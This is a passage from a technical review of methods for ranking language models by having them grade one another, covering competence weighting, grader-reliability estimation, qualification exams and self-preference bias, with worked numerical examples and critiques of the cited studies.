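The third row comes from a separate experiment that started with random weights and apparently removed no graders. It did no better than Peer Rank, so PiCO's advantage seems to come from removing weak graders. That is plausible because some graders were very poor. On Chatbot Arena, the rankings by Alpaca-13B alone and Dolly-12B alone had 73 and 71 inversions, so both were closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order itself.

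In the last row, GPT-3.5 grading alone had fewer inversions than PiCO on every set. Ning and colleagues present PiCO as nearly matching the best grader without knowing in advance which one it is. That would be valuable for a group of unknown models, but most people would have guessed that GPT-3.5 was the best grader in this group. Using it alone would have given them a slightly better ranking with much less grading.

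*UPME* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that can read images. It shares a senior researcher, Li Yuan, and nearly the same score formula with PiCO. In UPME, the grader writes a question about a picture and then judges two other models' answers to it. UPME minimises the average squared difference between weights and scores, whereas PiCO maximises their correlation. Minimising that difference alone would also allow a weight of zero for every grader, because all the scores would then be zero too. UPME therefore needs some further rule to exclude that solution.

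With six models, UPME's scores had a correlation of 0.944 with those on MMStar, a test with human-written questions and answers. Plain peer review reached 0.725 and Peer Rank 0.838. But weighting doesn't account for the whole improvement, because UPME also changes how answers are marked. It has graders assess how well an answer describes and reasons about the picture, and adds a score from CLIP, a program that measures how well text matches an image. A version with only these visual checks reached 0.903.

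### Many answers can be self-consistent

PiCO's goal is easier to satisfy than it may seem. Two lists of numbers have a perfect correlation of 1 whenever their points lie on a rising straight line, and the line can have any slope and any starting height. In the three-model matrix, at least three sets of weights meet this standard:

| Weights of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0.562, 0.438, 0 | 0.690, 0.588, 0.222 |
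| 0.432, 0.369, 0.199 | 0.648, 0.554, 0.298 |
| 0.377, 0.347, 0.276 | 0.630, 0.542, 0.328 |

The first row is Peer Rank's solution and the second is PeerRank's. In the third, each weight is proportional to the score plus 0.5. Any large enough number could replace 0.5, so there are endless other solutions. Correlation cannot show which is best, or whether C should have 28% of the vote or none.

Here the order stays the same, so the result is still reliable for a reader who cares only about ranks. But in the cohort where each model gives itself 0.80 and the others 0.35, the order depends entirely on the weights. Each score equals 0.35 plus 0.45 times the model's own weight, so any unequal weights correlate perfectly with the scores they produce. All six possible orders are equally self-consistent, and which one the search returns depends on where it started.

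Walsh gives an even simpler case, in which everyone gives themselves 1 and everyone else 0. He concludes that the m participants should each get 1/m. The rule produces those scores if it starts from plain averages, but it would also leave any other starting scores that add up to 1 unchanged. His remark that the starting point is usually not critical therefore does not apply here.

Self-votes cause the problem in both examples, and they matter much less among 15 graders. Two groups of models that each favour their own members could have the same effect without self-votes, so coalitions are a concern for any weighted scheme. Ning and colleagues repeated their experiment four times with different random seeds. On the full Chatbot Arena data, the number of inversions was 12 every time. On 40% of the MT-Bench data, it averaged 16 with a standard deviation of 6.4, so the result was far less stable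 with fewer verdicts.

PeerRank and Peer Rank start from equal weights, which makes the result repeatable but not necessarily correct. If a cohort overrates a certain style, models that write in that style get high scores, their votes gain weight, and they approve of the style again. The calculation still converges, and only evidence from outside the cohort could reveal the mistake.

### Judging conformity to a written set of values

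It is clear what it means for a weighted vote to be wrong about a mathematics problem, but less clear when the question is which model is kindest. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) applied competence weighting to this kind of question in *EigenBench*. They give the judges a "constitution", a short list of criteria for a trait or a system of values, and rank the models by how well their behaviour fits it. Under one of the eight criteria in their constitution for universal kindness, judges should prefer a response that "seems motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern".

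The method has five steps:

1. Two models respond to an everyday prompt, usually a question from the online forum r/AskReddit. They do not see the constitution.
2. A judge reads the constitution, comments on each response separately, and then chooses the better one or declares a tie on each criterion. It does not know which models wrote them. The judge also compares the responses in the opposite order, and if its preference flips, the result counts as a tie.
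3. A computer fits an extended Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts.
4. From the fitted model, it builds a trust matrix, with one row per judge and one column per contestant.
5. The leading eigenvector of the matrix gives the scores.

Instead of one strength that all judges perceive alike, EigenBench gives contestant j a list of numbers v(j), its "disposition", and judge i another list u(i), its "lens". The strength of j in the eyes of i comes from multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results, written u(i) · v(j). Leaving ties aside, the odds that judge i prefers j to k are

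e^(u(i) · v(j) − u(i) · v(k)) to 1.

As a constructed example, suppose the first number stands for warmth and the second for honesty. Contestant J has the disposition (0.8, 0.1) and K has (0.2, 0.9). A judge with the lens (1, 0.2) gives most weight to warmth, so it assigns J a strength of 0.82 and K a strength of 0.38, and prefers J by about 1.6 to 1. A judge with the lens (0.2, 1) assigns them 0.26 and 0.94 and prefers K by about 2 to 1. The model thus allows two judges to read the same constitution differently without treating either as mistaken. In practice, the computer finds the dimensions itself, and they need not correspond to a word like "warmth".

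Each entry T(i, j) of the trust matrix estimates the chance that judge i would pick j's response as the best if it saw everyone's. The entries in a row add up to 1 and include the judge's trust in itself. The final scores t satisfy

t(j) = Σ_i t(i) × T(i, j).

Chang and colleagues suggest picturing a rotating chair. The current judge chooses the model with the best response as the next judge, which then chooses its successor, and so on. t(j) is the long-run share of turns in which model j holds the chair. They solve the equation with EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for rating the members of a peer-to-peer computer network. It starts with equal scores and repeatedly multiplies them by the trust matrix until they stop changing.

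This calculation is equivalent to PeerRank's. Dividing each row of the three-model matrix by 1.5 turns it into a simple trust matrix, and its leading eigenvector is again 0.432, 0.369 and 0.199. EigenBench converts each model's share t to an Elo-like score with 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(n × t), where n is the number of models. This gives A about 1545, B 1518 and C 1410.

### Trust without a right answer

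In mathematics, giving strong models extra weight assumes that they make fewer mistakes. For kindness, it gives models the group considers kind more influence over what counts as kind. Chang and colleagues explicitly assume that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour does. They add that this probably depends on the trait. A kind model may well recognise kindness, but they see less reason to think that a plainspoken model is good at judging plain speech.

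When graders are weighted by their own standing, a minority interpretation of the constitution loses weight even if nobody has shown that it is wrong. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures and judged the figures' responses for kindness. The personas ranged from secular to religious, with Richard Feynman and Lenin near the secular end and Pope Francis at the religious end. If most of the personas were secular, their view of kindness would probably carry more weight, and adding more religious ones would shift the result. The score is best understood as a measure of how a particular group reads the constitution.

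Giving some of the weight to outside judges makes the ranking less circular. Chang and colleagues mix human trust scores into the matrix in fixed proportions. If people have a 30% share, 30% of each model's score comes directly from human verdicts, however the models rate one another, and the other 70% comes from the models, including the one being scored. Somebody still has to choose the people and their share, but others can inspect that choice.

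EigenBench's weights are fairly even. On kindness, the Elo scores of eight models ranged from 1551 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1435 for Llama 4 Maverick. Converting these scores back to weights gives Gemini 16.8% and Llama 8.6%, where an equal share would be 12.5%. With weights this similar, the result can't be far from a plain average of the rows. A comparison with equal weights would show whether trust weighting improves the ranking.

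### How well EigenBench recovers known differences

The most direct check used a model whose values other researchers had deliberately changed. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest of six small models on a constitution about being loving, at 1426. A version trained on that constitution scored 1573, and the original with the constitution in its prompt scored 1579, the two highest scores. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that both the training and the measurement work. The result is good evidence that the method detects a large, intended difference, but ranking two ordinary models that differ slightly is harder.

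They also tested it on the 448 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA, which do have right answers. Fifteen models judged one another's choices without the answer key. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by accuracy on 12 of the 105 pairs of models, a Kendall correlation of 0.77. Most of the errors were near the top. Kimi K2 was third by accuracy but eighth in the peer ranking, while only one pair among the six weakest models was in the wrong order.

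The weights again varied little. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy was 30.8% where guessing would give 25%, had 4.8% of the weight, and Grok 3 Mini, whose accuracy was 84.0%, had 7.4%. The success on GPQA may therefore be due almost entirely to the judges' combined knowledge, with the weighting adding very little. Judges also have a reason to agree on GPQA, because each question has one correct option. They have no such reason when they judge kindness, so success on GPQA does not guarantee success on kindness.

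Seven people, including some of the researchers, each judged kindness in about 50 scenarios. The researchers turned each person's and each model's verdicts into a list of trust scores for the eight models, then measured the distance between lists by adding up the differences. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another.

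The human average includes seven comparisons of a person with themselves, each with a distance of zero. Without those it is about 0.366, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. However, each person gave only about 400 verdicts, and random noise in samples that small inflates the distance between two people's lists. The comparison also looks at each judge separately, so it does not test the weighted ranking.

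The choice of prompts affected the ranking considerably. When the prompts were questions from r/AskReddit, the kindness ranking of five models, from first to last, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3. When they were opening messages that volunteers had written to chatbots, Grok 4 rose from 1468 to 1559 and moved from fourth to second, while GPT-4.1 dropped from 1478 to 1403 and came last. Rewording the constitution mattered less. When each model wrote its own version of a constitution on conservatism from the same ten principles, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points, and no version clearly favoured the model that wrote it.

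## Whether strong contestants are good graders

The consistency assumption behind competence weighting can mean any of three things:

- Across a cohort, models that answer better also tend to grade better.
- On a particular task, a model that can solve it grades other models' answers better than one that can't.
- Weighting graders by their own scores brings the ranking closer to the truth than equal weights do.

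Even if better contestants are better graders, weighting each model's votes by its strength as a contestant may improve the ranking very little, because the weights are nearly equal, the graders make the same mistakes, or two models end up with most of the vote. Weighting can still help when answering and grading ability are only weakly related, if it gives almost no weight to a few graders that are close to guessing.

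### Answering and grading compared

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PRE*, used eleven models from 2023 as both contestants and graders. The models summarised 100 BBC news articles and answered 100 open-ended questions, and paid workers rated the output of seven of them. Nine of the eleven models also had a place on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard of September 2023. The table sets that place beside the share of each model's pairwise judgments that matched human preferences:

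| Model | Leaderboard place (of 28) | Summaries | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 73.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude-1 | 2 | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 7 | 57.2% | 58.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14 | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 18 | 56.2% | 54.1% |
| RWKV-4-Raven-7B | 21 | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 22 | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 25 | 69.2% | 65.4% |

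(The places for RWKV and Alpaca belong to larger versions of those models.)

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between leaderboard place and grading accuracy is 0.42 for summaries and 0.62 for open questions. Without FastChat-T5, it rises to 0.83 and 0.95, so among the other eight, stronger contestants are generally better graders. FastChat-T5 ranked last as a contestant but was the second-best grader of summaries, and competence weighting would have given its grades almost no influence. Chu and colleagues suspect that its training on instructions happened to suit this kind of rating.

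Much of the correlation comes from models that could barely grade. Vicuna, RWKV and Alpaca did little better than chance. When the prompt asked for a mark from 1 to 5 instead of a choice, RWKV's agreement on summaries was zero because its replies contained no usable marks. It is therefore reasonable to drop a grader that scores very low as a contestant, but these results are less useful for deciding how to divide the vote among capable graders.

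A newer comparison also weakens the link between a model's strength as a contestant and its skill as a grader. In *Auto-PRE*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, on the same two tasks and on replies in everyday dialogue. GPT-4's pairwise judgments were more accurate on all three, by 2.5 points on summaries, 6.6 on open questions and 3.5 on dialogue. When the models gave marks instead, DeepSeek-R1-0528 did better in three of six comparisons. Training a model to reason through hard problems evidently doesn't guarantee that it will judge ordinary writing better than an older model.

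Grading skill can also vary by subject. Yin and colleagues ranked models using one grader at a time and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. On the general questions of MT-Bench, the correlation was 0.815 with LLaMA-3-70B as the grader and 0.938 with Qwen2-70B. In mathematics, the figures were 0.934 and 0.942. A single weight for LLaMA-3-70B across subjects would be too high for the general questions or too low for mathematics.

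### Grading a task the grader cannot solve

Suppose a grader marks a mathematics problem by solving it and then choosing the answer that matches its own. One of the two answers is right and the other is wrong. Let p be the chance that the grader solves the problem, and m the chance that, when it fails, it makes the same mistake as the wrong answer. If its result matches neither answer, it guesses. Its accuracy as a grader is then

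p + (1 − p) × (1 − m)/2.

With p at 0.6 and m at 0.5, the grader's overall accuracy is 0.7. But on the problems it can't solve, its accuracy is only 0.25, which is worse than a coin toss. A high overall accuracy can hide this weakness, which does the most harm on the hardest problems, where most graders fail and the best contestant may be the only one with the right answer.

But grading can take less skill than doing the task. A proof can be easier to check than to find, and a reader who writes poor summaries can still notice that a summary contains the wrong name. FastChat-T5's results are consistent with this. However, GPT-4 made mistakes when grading existing questions in the pilot by Bai and colleagues, which suggests that a grader does better when it knows the answer.

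Chu and colleagues' figures cannot settle this, because they give only one accuracy for each grader over a whole set of tasks. A direct test would compare each grader's accuracy in judging answers to questions it had answered correctly with its accuracy on questions it had got wrong. Comparing each grader with itself would keep differences in general ability from affecting the result. The Agents-as-Peers runs on TruthfulQA and GSM8K suit this test, since the models both answered and graded the same questions. If graders were much worse on questions they had failed, it would make more sense to vary each grader's weight by question than to keep it fixed.

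### How much the weights improve a ranking

Ning and colleagues tested the assumption by changing only the weights in PiCO. The table shows how many of the 105 pairs of models came out in the wrong order, compared with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena:

| Weights | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| One grader alone, average of all graders | 38.8 |
| Equal weights | 24 |
| Weights that follow the human ranking | 23 |
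| Learned weights | 18 |

In the third row, the weights fall in even steps from 1 for the model that people rank highest to 0 for the one they rank lowest. This is close to an ideal test of weighting by standing, because the weights use the correct ranking, with no estimation error. They corrected one pair, which could be chance, since the number of wrong pairs had a standard deviation of 1.3 when Ning and colleagues repeated the equal vote on random samples of 70% of the verdicts. Still, on all three of their question sets, weights that followed the human ranking did better than equal weights, and reversed weights did worse.

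The learned weights corrected six pairs, and most of that gain can't be explained by knowing which models are better contestants. The learned weights may be more unequal than evenly stepped weights, which leave a panel equivalent to about 11 equally weighted graders and still give the bottom seven models a fifth of the vote. Or the search may find graders whose verdicts fit the rest of the data, whatever their own rank. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the learned weights but giving the largest to the model that people rank highest, the next largest to the second, and so on. If the gain survives, it comes from the inequality of the weights, and if it disappears, the search has found something about individual graders that can't be inferred from their rank.

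Combining many graders with equal votes did more than any of these weights, since it brought the count down from 38.8 to 24.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the weights from Decentralized Arena. The table shows the correlation with Chatbot Arena:

| Questions | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.957 | 0.949 |
| Mathematics | 0.959 | 0.953 |

These gains are small but larger than the spread from shuffling the order in which models joined the list. That spread doesn't include the effect of choosing different questions or models. In another of the paper's experiments, the weighted system scored 0.962 in mathematics, which differs from its score here by half the gain from weighting. An evaluator with a large and varied panel can expect to gain little by weighting graders by their standing. The choice of grader matters far more when an evaluator uses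 only one.

### PRE's exam against human labels

An evaluator can find good graders by testing grading directly. PRE (Peer Review Evaluator) begins with a qualification exam in which each candidate judges answers that people have already judged. A candidate qualifies as a grader only if it matches the human preference more than 60% of the time, regardless of how well it performs as a contestant.

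A grader that agrees with people on a share p of the exam then receives the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

At 50% agreement the weight is 0, at 60% it is 0.41, and at 80% it is 1.39. If graders err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, these weights give the most accurate vote possible. If a panel has one grader that is right 80% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, equal votes make the panel right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than its best grader alone. The formula gives the best grader more weight than the other two combined, so the panel is right 80% of the time.

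When graders are closer in ability, the weights often don't change the result. Based on their overall agreement on summaries, GPT-4, ChatGLM-Pro and FastChat-T5 would have weights of 1.03, 0.82 and 0.81. Any two would outvote the third, as with equal votes.

Chu and colleagues found much the same in practice. The results barely changed when they lowered the pass mark to 55% or removed it, or when they gave every grader the same weight. Accuracy fell noticeably only when they removed both the pass mark and the weights. Either one is enough to limit the influence of graders that guess, because a grader with 51% agreement has a weight of only 0.04 even if it passes.

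In pairwise comparisons, the full panel agreed with people on 74.4% of summaries and 78.4% of open questions, less than a percentage point better than GPT-4 alone on each. The panel's lead was larger when graders gave scores from 1 to 5. It reached 73.3% agreement on summaries, against GPT-4's 69.6%, and 69.4% on open questions, against 63.3%. A panel without GPT-4 still reached 73.3% on summaries and 74.0% on open questions in pairwise comparisons, so the method did not depend entirely on the strongest grader.

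The human labels that define success are uncertain. Five workers judged each item, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for ratings and 0.30 for preferences. The qualifying exam also included summaries by three of the candidates, GPT-3.5, FastChat-T5 and Alpaca-7B, so each of them judged some of its own work.

### Auto-PRE's exam without labels

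Chen and colleagues replaced PRE's exam with three tests that need no human labels:

1. Consistency. The grader compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. Its score is the share of cases in which it picks the same answer.
2. Pertinence. The grader compares a relevant but plainer answer with a polished answer to a different question. For example, GPT-4 turned a request to define "Christian" into a request to explain Buddhism. The score is the share of cases in which the grader prefers the relevant answer.
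3. Self-confidence. The grader should be more confident when it compares answers of very different quality than when the answers are similar. It scores 1 if so and 0 if not.

The third test uses the probability that the model assigned to its verdict. Some companies do not release these probabilities, so Chen and colleagues asked those companies' models to state their confidence instead. The average of the three scores determines a grader's weight.

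Seven graders took the exam, and the table shows how often different panels agreed with human preferences in pairwise judging:

| Panel | Summaries | Open questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven graders | 74.0% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Consistency test only | 73.8% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| PRE's human-labelled exam | 74.2% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Auto-PRE | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7% | 78.2% | 80.9% |

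The automatic exam did as well as the human one and cost less than $1, compared with about $115. Selecting graders helped most for dialogue, where it added 7.5 points, and made almost no difference for summaries. In dialogue, GPT-4 was 6.8 points more accurate than the next-best grader in the group, so an open panel diluted its votes. The leading graders of summaries were closer in accuracy.

On open questions, only GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro passed all three tests. A panel of two can do little to correct the errors of its stronger member, and this one was only 0.06 points more accurate than GPT-4 alone. FastChat-T5 again qualified for the panel on summaries, though weighting it by its score as a contestant would have excluded it.

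A grader can pass these tests and still be biased. One that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, because it gives the same verdict whichever order the answers appear in. The pertinence test can detect this bias only when the irrelevant answers are longer. The pass marks for consistency and pertinence are also the candidates' own average scores, so unless all the candidates score the same on a test, at least one passes it and at least one fails it, however good or poor the group is.

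The self-confidence test also requires a rough ranking in advance. Chen and colleagues assumed that answers from GPT-4 and RWKV would differ greatly in quality, and that answers from GPT-4 and Claude would be similar. That was a safe assumption for those models, but someone evaluating a dozen unknown models would first need to produce a rough ranking, perhaps from a round in which every model's vote counts equally.

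### Estimating reliability from the verdicts

It is also possible to estimate how reliable the graders are from the verdicts that produce the ranking. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per grader to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that grader k prefers contestant i to contestant j becomes

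1 / (1 + e^(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j)))),

where s is a contestant's quality and γ is how sharply the grader responds to differences in quality. If i is ahead of j by 1, a grader with a γ of 3 prefers i 95% of the time, one with a γ of 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.05 does so 51% of the time. Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

A computer fits s and γ together. During the fit, each verdict moves the two contestants' scores in proportion to

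γ(k) × (actual result − expected result),

so an equally surprising verdict counts three times as much from a grader with a γ of 3 as from one with a γ of 1. A model's own score has no effect on its γ, even if it is also a contestant. In a peer ranking, every model would get both numbers, and comparing them would be a cheap check on whether good contestants make sharp graders.

The verdicts alone cannot determine these numbers, because doubling all the quality scores and halving every γ leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every score. Xu and colleagues therefore require the scores to add up to 0 and the logarithms of the γ values to add up to 0. At least two contestants must also differ in quality, because if all were equal, every grader would be guessing and nothing could distinguish the graders. Under these conditions, only one set of scores and γ values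 produces any given set of probabilities.

They also require every γ to be positive. Otherwise, reversing the ranking and making every γ negative would give the same probabilities. The requirement rules out the reversed ranking by assuming that all graders prefer better answers, at least slightly. If most graders preferred worse answers, the fit would rank the worst contestants highest.

Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of verdicts grows, and they derive confidence intervals. The proof assumes that every grader has some chance of judging every pair. Self-exclusion violates this assumption because a model never judges its own contests. The fit may still have a single solution if the remaining contests link all the models and graders, but the proof as stated doesn't guarantee it.

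### What the judge-aware fit gains

In simulations, about 95% of the judge-aware model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score. The ordinary model's intervals missed it more often as data accumulated, because they narrowed around wrong values. The simulated verdicts were generated from the judge-aware model itself, so the comparison favours that model.

The ordinary model can rank contestants correctly even when its values are wrong. If every grader judges every pair equally often, the better contestant has the higher expected win rate whatever the graders' γ values, so the model gets the order right with enough verdicts. In that case, the extra parameter corrects the gaps between contestants and reduces the number of verdicts needed. It matters more for the order when some pairs are judged mostly by weak graders.

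Ten model judges ranked 20 older contestants on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation with a ranking from human votes was 0.9955 for the judge-aware fit and 0.9699 for the ordinary one. This is the most persuasive result, since the human votes come from outside the method. Xu and colleagues point out that their fit moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people would have put it. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with almost identical intervals of roughly 0.51 to 0.94, so the fit does not clearly separate the two.

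They also report narrower judge-aware intervals, with an average width of 0.264 compared with 0.278 for the ordinary ones. But the two sets of scores use different scales. The judge-aware scores span 1.31 from top to bottom, and the ordinary scores span 1.93. As a share of the span, the judge-aware intervals are wider, at 20% compared with 14%.

Another experiment combined two judges that the researchers considered good with six they considered weaker. Including γ in the fit raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference was the judge-aware method's own ranking from all the available verdicts, so the experiment shows that the method can approximate its full ranking with mostly weaker judges, but not that the full ranking is correct.

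The estimated values of γ were very uneven:

| Judge | γ |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 3.511 |
| Moonshot v1 128K | 2.914 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.844 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.872 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.419 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.627 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.046 |

The top two judges are the ones the researchers had picked in advance, though Qwen3-235B, from the "weaker" group, came very close. Size did not predict γ well, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had about 30 times the γ of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, whose verdicts were nearly random. A γ has meaning only within its own panel, because the logarithms of the panel's γ values must add up to 0. For example, removing the DeepSeek model and rescaling would lower all the other values by about a third.

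### How following the majority looks like skill

Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how sharply a grader separates contestants along the fitted ranking, not whether the grader is objectively correct. The fitted ranking comes from the graders' own verdicts, so a grader that agrees with the majority gets a high γ even when the majority is wrong.

In a constructed example, contestant A writes long answers with mistakes and contestant B writes short, correct ones. Four graders like long answers and prefer A 80% of the time. The fifth checks the facts and prefers B 80% of the time. With equal votes, A wins 68% of the judgments. The judge-aware fit places A above B to match the four graders. It can't give the fifth a negative γ, so it pushes that grader's γ towards 0, and the only accurate grader no longer counts. The fit still wrongly ranks A above B, and with more confidence than equal votes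 did, since it puts the chance that one of the four prefers A at 80%.

The model assumes that graders' mistakes are independent given quality and γ, but graders with similar training may make the same mistakes. Kimi K2 and Moonshot v1 come from the same company, so their high values could partly reflect agreement with each other, although they may simply be good judges.

An exam with human labels would identify the four graders that favor long answers, unless the people who wrote the labels favor them too. It is less useful against a grader that always votes with the majority. If the majority is right in 75% of cases, such a grader also scores 75%, passes PRE's exam and gets a weight of 1.1, but its vote can't correct any of the majority's mistakes.

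## Self-preference when the grader is also a contestant

The exams and statistical fits in the previous section give each grader one reliability figure for all the answers it judges. But a grader can be accurate about other models and still show self-preference, rating its own answers higher than they deserve. This bias is hard to measure because the evaluator doesn't yet know the true quality of the answers.

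### Why a gap between marks is not proof

Here is a constructed example with the average marks from one model, J, and from its peers:

| | J's answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from J | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Marks from the other graders | 8.5 | 7.5 |

J rates its own answers two points above everybody else's. That doesn't prove bias, because the other graders also put J ahead, by one point. Comparing J's marks for itself with its peers' marks for the same answers avoids this problem but runs into another. The gap is only half a point, because J is strict and gives other models half a point less than its peers do. Correcting for both quality and severity gives

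(9.0 − 7.0) − (8.5 − 7.5) = 1.0 point.

Agents-as-Peers reports the simple gap between self-marks and peer marks as its self contrast. This gap therefore understates J's self-preference by half, and it overstates the self-preference of a lenient grader.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model graders, makes a similar double correction. It measures how much more a grader favours answers from its own model or family than human annotators do, then subtracts the same excess measured for six control graders. The remaining excess was positive for most grader-model pairs.

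In a peer ranking without human labels, even the corrected gap relies on the other graders being right. If J alone solved a hard problem, its peers would underrate its answer, and J's accurate grade would look like favouritism.

### Comparison with gold judgments

One way out is to bring in judges with no stake in the contest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treated the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold", meaning correct, and had other models judge contests that included their own answers. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

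DBG = the win rate a grader gives itself − the win rate the gold judges give it.

On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. The gold judges gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points, and if anything it had underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' grades would look like mild self-preference.

The gold judges are models too, so a difference this small may not mean much. When people compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, they preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the gold judges preferred it 66% of the time. But the people and the gold judges agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs.

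The researchers also express the score with the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is the true quality gap between the grader and its opponent, b is the grader's bias towards itself, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), then

DBG = the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

With a bias of 0.5, a grader that is level with its opponent gains 12 points of win rate, while one that is already 3 ahead on the same scale gains less than 2. Self-preference therefore distorts rankings most between closely matched models, where the ranking is already least certain. In one contest it changed the winner. The gold judges gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 49.0% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, and the model gave itself 53.8%.

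Small models had by far the highest DBG scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The researchers conclude that larger models are less biased. However, a grader that chose at random would give itself 50%, and if the gold judges gave it 8%, its DBG score would be 42 points even though it had no preference for its own answers. So the score can't distinguish a grader that favors its own answers from one that can't tell good answers from bad.

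### Justified and harmful preference

On questions with a right answer, nobody needs gold judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They kept the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right and calculated two shares:

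legitimate share = times the grader chose its own answer and was right / times it chose its own answer

harmful share = times it chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong and the other was right

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 96.6%. Its harmful share was 86%.

The legitimate share and the harmful share can both be high. If a grader's own answer is right on 90 of 100 such questions, it might choose that answer on 89 of the 90 and on 8 of the 10 it got wrong. The legitimate share is then 89/97, or 92%, and the harmful share is 8/10, or 80%. Most of the grader's votes for itself are justified because its answers are usually right, but its votes miss 8 of its 10 mistakes.

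Across the eleven graders, accuracy in answering correlated with accuracy in judging at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. These correlations seem to support the consistency assumption, but they may be weak evidence of how well the models grade contests between others, because every contest in the test included the grader's own answer. A model that always voted for itself would judge accurately whenever it answered accurately.

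A grader can have a high harmful share without being partial to its own answers. If it judges by solving the problem again, it may repeat its mistake and choose the answer that contains it, whoever wrote that answer.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation with a control. They took questions on which a grader's answer was worse than an opponent's and recorded the probability that the grader would vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced its answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent, and measured the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

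average of P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer).

The results varied widely between graders and tests:

| Grader and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
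| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Most of what earlier studies called self-preference therefore probably came from ordinary difficulty with hard questions.

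The 10.4% is a poor guide to any particular grader, though. The 89.6% matches the plain average of the reductions in 50 of the published results, which includes reductions of more than 100% for graders that turned out to prefer the other model's bad answer. These graders offset the ones that clearly favour themselves. Some individual results also rest on few questions, such as the 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500.

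Another model's wrong answer might be easier to spot than the grader's own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only control answers that reached the same wrong result as the grader's. The findings held, though with more uncertainty.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average marks out of 10 differed by no more than 0.25. The grader saw each pair in both orders. Its bias is

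share of equal pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − the same share for a designated answer when two other models compete.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured their opponents and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

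The baseline corrects for inconsistency but can't remove general preferences for a style, although the researchers say it does. Either of the two other models' answers may be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers changes. If LongCat-Flash favors long, friendly answers and also writes them, the measure will count that as self-preference.

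### Eight models judge 620 medical answers

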